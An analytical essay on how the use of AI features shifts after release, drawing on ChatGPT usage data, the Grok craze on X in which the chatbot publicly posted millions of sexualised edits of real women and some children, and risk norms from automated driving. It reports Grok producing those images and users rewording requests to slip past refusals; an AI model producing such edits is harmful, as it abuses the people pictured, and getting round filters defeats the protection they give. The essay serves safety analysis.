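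The shift towards personal use did not happen everywhere. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the split between work and everything else, including coursework, had been stable since mid-2024 in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, where about 80% of conversations were unrelated to work. Updating that figure using the worldwide trend would have given 80% × 73/53, or 110%. In Brazil, the split was almost even in early 2023 and then moved towards 80% unrelated to work.

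The rise in multimedia use has a clearer cause. At the end of March 2025, OpenAI released a better image generator, and people started turning their photos into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Pandey (2025), in *The AI Ghibli Effect Propels ChatGPT Usage and Revenue*, reports that ChatGPT's app passed 200 million weekly users for the first time in the week of the announcement. The better generator and the craze arrived together, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth each caused.

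### Grok's edited photos

Most Ghibli-style pictures were harmless, but a similar craze nine months later on the social network X was harmful. X belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok has a public account there. Users can ask Grok to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests soared.

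*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase. The two main estimates of how many were sexualised come from these New York Times journalists and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse.

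| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Both groups used AI to classify the images. The journalists also checked a selection by hand, and they describe their estimate as conservative. The gap between the two shares comes from who and what each group counted, not from chance. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's count as 12,995 of 20,000, and the 95% margin of error for a sample that large is less than one percentage point.

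The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents about 230 posted ones, which gives an estimate of 23,000. Because the sample contained only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither estimate counts victims. The CCDH counted people in swimwear or underwear, which could include users who, like Musk, had asked for a picture of themselves. One person could also appear in hundreds of images. But the CCDH sampled images Grok had publicly posted on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), so its estimate leaves out anything people made in private.

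Nobody has published the share of images that were sexualised before the craze. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been, the number of sexualised images would have risen almost sixfold, so that is the smallest possible increase. If 10% had been, the number would have risen 58-fold, with the total number of images growing about 14-fold and the sexualised share about fourfold.

#### What the restrictions changed

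On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. The following week, X announced that it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Afterwards, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

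The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app still made images undressing real people. Conger and colleagues give no number of sexualised images after the restrictions, and public posts cannot show how many users switched to the app. The fall on X is therefore good evidence that fewer people saw such images in public, but weaker evidence that people made fewer of them.

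### What makes people change their use

A new capability is the simplest cause of an exposure shift, because a chatbot that cannot edit photos cannot produce a sexualised edit, however many people want one. But Grok was already making tens of thousands of images a day before Musk's posts, and other "nudifying" tools had existed for years. Imran Ahmed, who heads the CCDH, said those tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had on X.

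Ease of use, quality and price affect how many people use a capability. TechSpot reports that long-standing ChatGPT users often send the same number of messages a day for long periods and only send more after OpenAI releases a new feature or upgrade. The number of images fell when X's paywall made people pay for an account they had used for free, which is evidence that price affects use.

Refusals can suppress a use or merely hide it from usage counts. Suppose 1% of image requests are for sexualised edits and a model refuses 99% of them, so only 0.01% of all requests produce such an edit. If the next version refuses half, that share rises 50-fold even though users want the same things as before. Before the change, a count of finished images would have shown almost none of the demand, while a count of requests would have shown all of it. Users also learn to avoid the words that trigger a refusal.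 A count of bikini requests misses someone who asks for a leotard instead, though the woman in the photo may object just as much.

Publicity can increase use without any change to the system. Grok's public posts, unlike private chats, also advertised what it could do. Bad publicity can reduce use or send people to a competitor. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits that chatbots send to other websites fell from 84.21% to 76.85% in the year to April 2026. It also describes a spike for Claude in March, which eased as "QuitGPT", a wave of people leaving ChatGPT, subsided.

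The figures count website visits rather than messages, but they suggest how an event affecting one provider could change a rival's usage shares. For example, coding made up 35% of Claude's use in February. If newcomers from ChatGPT had added 30 messages about other subjects for every 100 existing ones, coding's share would have fallen to 35 / 130, or 27%. Programmers using Claude would have sent as many messages as before, and a coding fault would have been just as dangerous to them.

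### Uses that do not exist yet

A new feature's usage share is zero before release, so any harm estimate that multiplies by this share is also zero, no matter how harmful the feature's use would be after release.

Collecting more data before a feature launches would not help predict how people will use it. If a sample of a million messages contains no cases of a use, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that its share is below three in a million. That bound holds only while people keep using the product in the same way, and new features are meant to change how they use it. Replaying old conversations with a new model also misses the new uses, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to use a tool it does not have.

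Users ask for things a chatbot can't do, so some demand for a feature is visible before its release. A provider could count these failed requests, but the count would underestimate demand. People stop asking once they learn that the chatbot can't do something, and many of those who asked Grok for bikini pictures may not have thought of it until they saw someone else's.

### Automated vehicles that change their own exposure

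Engineers working on automated driving cannot simply use statistics from human drivers either. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* discusses an earlier study that counted the types of scenario experienced drivers met on a prescribed route. According to the paper, however, exposure to such scenarios depends on the automated system, which might brake earlier, overtake less often or choose another route.

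If other vehicles cut in front of human drivers 0.4 times an hour, they might cut in front of an automated car 0.8 times an hour if it keeps a longer gap, because other drivers have more room to move into. To have no more crashes than before, the automated car would have to handle each case twice as reliably. The longer gap may make that possible by giving it more time to brake, but an estimate based on human exposure would miss both the extra cut-ins and the extra braking time.

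*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) includes this dependence in its notation, where P<sub>C</sub>(φ) is the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving has the property φ when the car uses component C, such as the software that detects other vehicles. Replacing C can change both how often the car makes mistakes and how often it is in a position where a mistake is dangerous. Similarly, replacing a language model can change both how often it fails and what people use it for. Combining the old model's usage shares with the new model's failure rates assumes that people will use both models in the same way.

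A car's exposure to pedestrians can also be reduced on purpose, by changing its route. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) assume that a car meets a pedestrian on the road once every 1,000 hours on urban roads with traffic at 50 km/h, and once every ten million hours on fast motorways. If a car does half its driving on these urban roads and the rest on motorways, it meets a pedestrian about once every 2,000 hours. If a route planner cut the urban share to a tenth of all driving, the car would meet one about once every 10,000 hours. Its brakes and sensors would be no better, and it would spend more time at speeds where other kinds of crash are more severe.

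### Fixing the tolerable harm first

An ASIL depends on an exposure estimate, so the rating can become outdated when exposure changes. A quantitative risk norm starts instead with the harm that society will tolerate, stated as a minimum average time between accidents of each severity. Krook and colleagues combine such a norm with "precautionary safety", in which an automated car adjusts its driving to its own abilities, the conditions and the incidents it should expect.

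Their example concerns collisions with pedestrians, with impact speed as the measure of severity. They base the norm on Swedish accident data and an estimate of the total hours that people drive. The largest acceptable chance of a collision per pedestrian encountered is

(average time between encounters) / (minimum average time between collisions)

The last two columns apply this to the two kinds of road.

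| Impact speed | Tolerable frequency | Limit per encounter, urban road at 50 km/h | Limit per encounter, motorway at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | Once in 100,000 hours | 1% | None |
| 10–20 km/h | Once in 1 million hours | 0.1% | None |
| 20–30 km/h | Once in 10 million hours | 0.01% | None |
| 30–40 km/h | Once in 100 million hours | 0.001% | 10% |
| Over 40 km/h | Once in 1 billion hours | 0.0001% | 1% |

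"None" means that pedestrians are so rare on motorways that the car would meet the norm even if it hit every one at that speed. Stricter limits still apply to faster impacts, which makes this less callous than it looks. If simulations show that the car would exceed a limit at a given speed, it is not allowed to drive that fast on that road.

This is the same division as Myers and Saigol's λ / e, with average times in place of rates. Its advantage for language models is that the norm stays fixed when use changes. Suppose a platform decides that its filter may let through no more than ten sexualised edits of real people a day. With 1,000 requests a day, the filter can miss at most 1% of them. During the craze, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. With that many requests, the filter can miss at most 0.005%, and a filter that still missed 1% would let through 2,000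 a day.

Krook and colleagues set their norm per hour of driving, which does not account for the number of cars. A norm per image would be a poor choice for Grok because it could harm people who did not use it. If the total number of images had grown 14-fold while the share that was sexualised stayed the same, a norm per image would have allowed 14 times as many sexualised images, whereas a daily limit on their number would not have.

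Choosing a tolerable number is harder. Carmakers can compare automated cars with the accident records of human drivers, but a new kind of image abuse has no similar baseline. Few companies would publish the number of sexualised images of children they would tolerate. Setting the number at zero does not settle how good the filter must be, because no test can show that a filter never fails.

### Releasing a feature when its exposure is unknown

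A risk norm specifies how reliable a feature has to be for a given amount of use. The developer still has to estimate that use or limit it to what the safeguards can handle.

#### Staged release

A developer can release a feature to a few users first, measure what they do with it, then expand. This replaces the zero in the old usage data with a measured figure. But early users may be more technical or better behaved than later ones, and a small trial can miss a craze entirely.

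Suppose each public image inspires an average of 1.5 more when everyone has access. If only 10% have access, most viewers can't join in, and each image inspires only 0.15 more. A trial that starts with 100 images would end with about 118 in total. Multiplying by ten would give a prediction of 1,180 images after the full release. But with full access, 1,000 initial images would lead to about 58,000 new ones in the tenth round of imitation alone, if interest lasted that long. To detect this growth in a trial, the developer would have to release the feature to groups of people who follow one another, such as everyone in one country.

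Developers can also restrict what a new feature does. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes limiting the operational design domain as the most common approach for highly automated vehicles. An image editor could similarly start with landscapes and pets and refuse photos of people. However, Zhang and colleagues know of no method for defining a design domain completely, so its boundary may be vague. X had this problem when its ban on "revealing clothing" did not clearly exclude leotards. Zhang and colleagues also consider the number of miles driven far from sufficient for judging risk. For the same reason, a million harmless edits in a trial would be weak evidence of safety if nobody had tried to edit a stranger's photo.

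#### Forecasts from similar launches

Estimating a new feature's use from the history of earlier features is better than assuming zero, but the estimate can be far too high or too low. The multimedia share of ChatGPT messages rose about 3.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. An analyst who expected the same increase from the next major image generator, which OpenAI released in April 2026, would have forecast a share of about 25%. The actual share that quarter was 7.8%, perhaps because most people who wanted to make pictures with ChatGPT were already doing so.

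A forecast for Grok based on the obvious precedent would have been much too low. Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more than 40 times as many sexualised images in nine days. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than an image, but the forum also lacked the features that made Grok's edits spread, including a huge audience and a free tool that anybody could use with one sentence. A forecaster should get a range from several launches that had similar distribution as well as similar technology.

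#### Upper-bound scenarios

Instead of forecasting use, a developer can assume the worst case and ask whether the safeguards would hold. This works only if the worst case also covers the volume of use. If a developer had assumed that all of Grok's images would be sexualised, but that there would be no more of them than in late December, it would have expected at most 311,762 sexualised images in nine days. That is less than a fifth of the lower estimate of the actual number.

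A cap can make the bound reliable. If a million people have access and each may edit five photos a day, there can be at most five million edits a day. The developer can then test whether the filter would meet the norm if all of them were abusive. If it would not, the developer can lower the cap or delay the launch. But people can get around a cap by using several accounts, and a cap low enough to be safe may make the feature useless. If a developer applied this worst case to every feature without a cap, all of them would look dangerous, which would not help the developer decide which needs the most attention.

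#### Monitoring with a trigger

After release, the developer can track how often people use the feature and reassess the risk when a count crosses a threshold. That count should be of a specific dangerous request, such as edits that remove clothing. Waiting for an exposure class to change would be too slow, as the multimedia figures show.

Public usage statistics come out too late to show a brief craze as it happens. OpenAI updated its *Signals individual data* (2026) on 26 October with figures up to September. Only eight days passed between Musk's post and X's paywall, so a similar craze could begin and end between two updates. The dataset's topics are also too broad to distinguish an edited family photo from an abusive one.

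A provider can see its own traffic much sooner. Grok's average output rose from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000, so even an alarm set at three times the normal level would have gone off. But detection does not seem to have been the main obstacle. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that a surge of traffic had brought the company's highest engagement ever, but he did not mention the images. The paywall came two days later, and at the average rate, each day of delay added about 200,000 sexualised images of women.

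A trigger is therefore of little use unless the developer has decided beforehand how to respond when it goes off, such as by switching off photo edits until someone has reviewed them. Otherwise, staff may have to decide whether to act while traffic is at a record high. The developer also needs to keep monitoring use after the launch period, because OpenAI found that users keep trying new kinds of task for months after they sign up.

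Even a quick response comes after some harm has occurred. That may be acceptable for a feature that sometimes produces ugly pictures, but even one sexualised image of a child is too many, so the safeguards have to work before anyone knows how often people will request such images.
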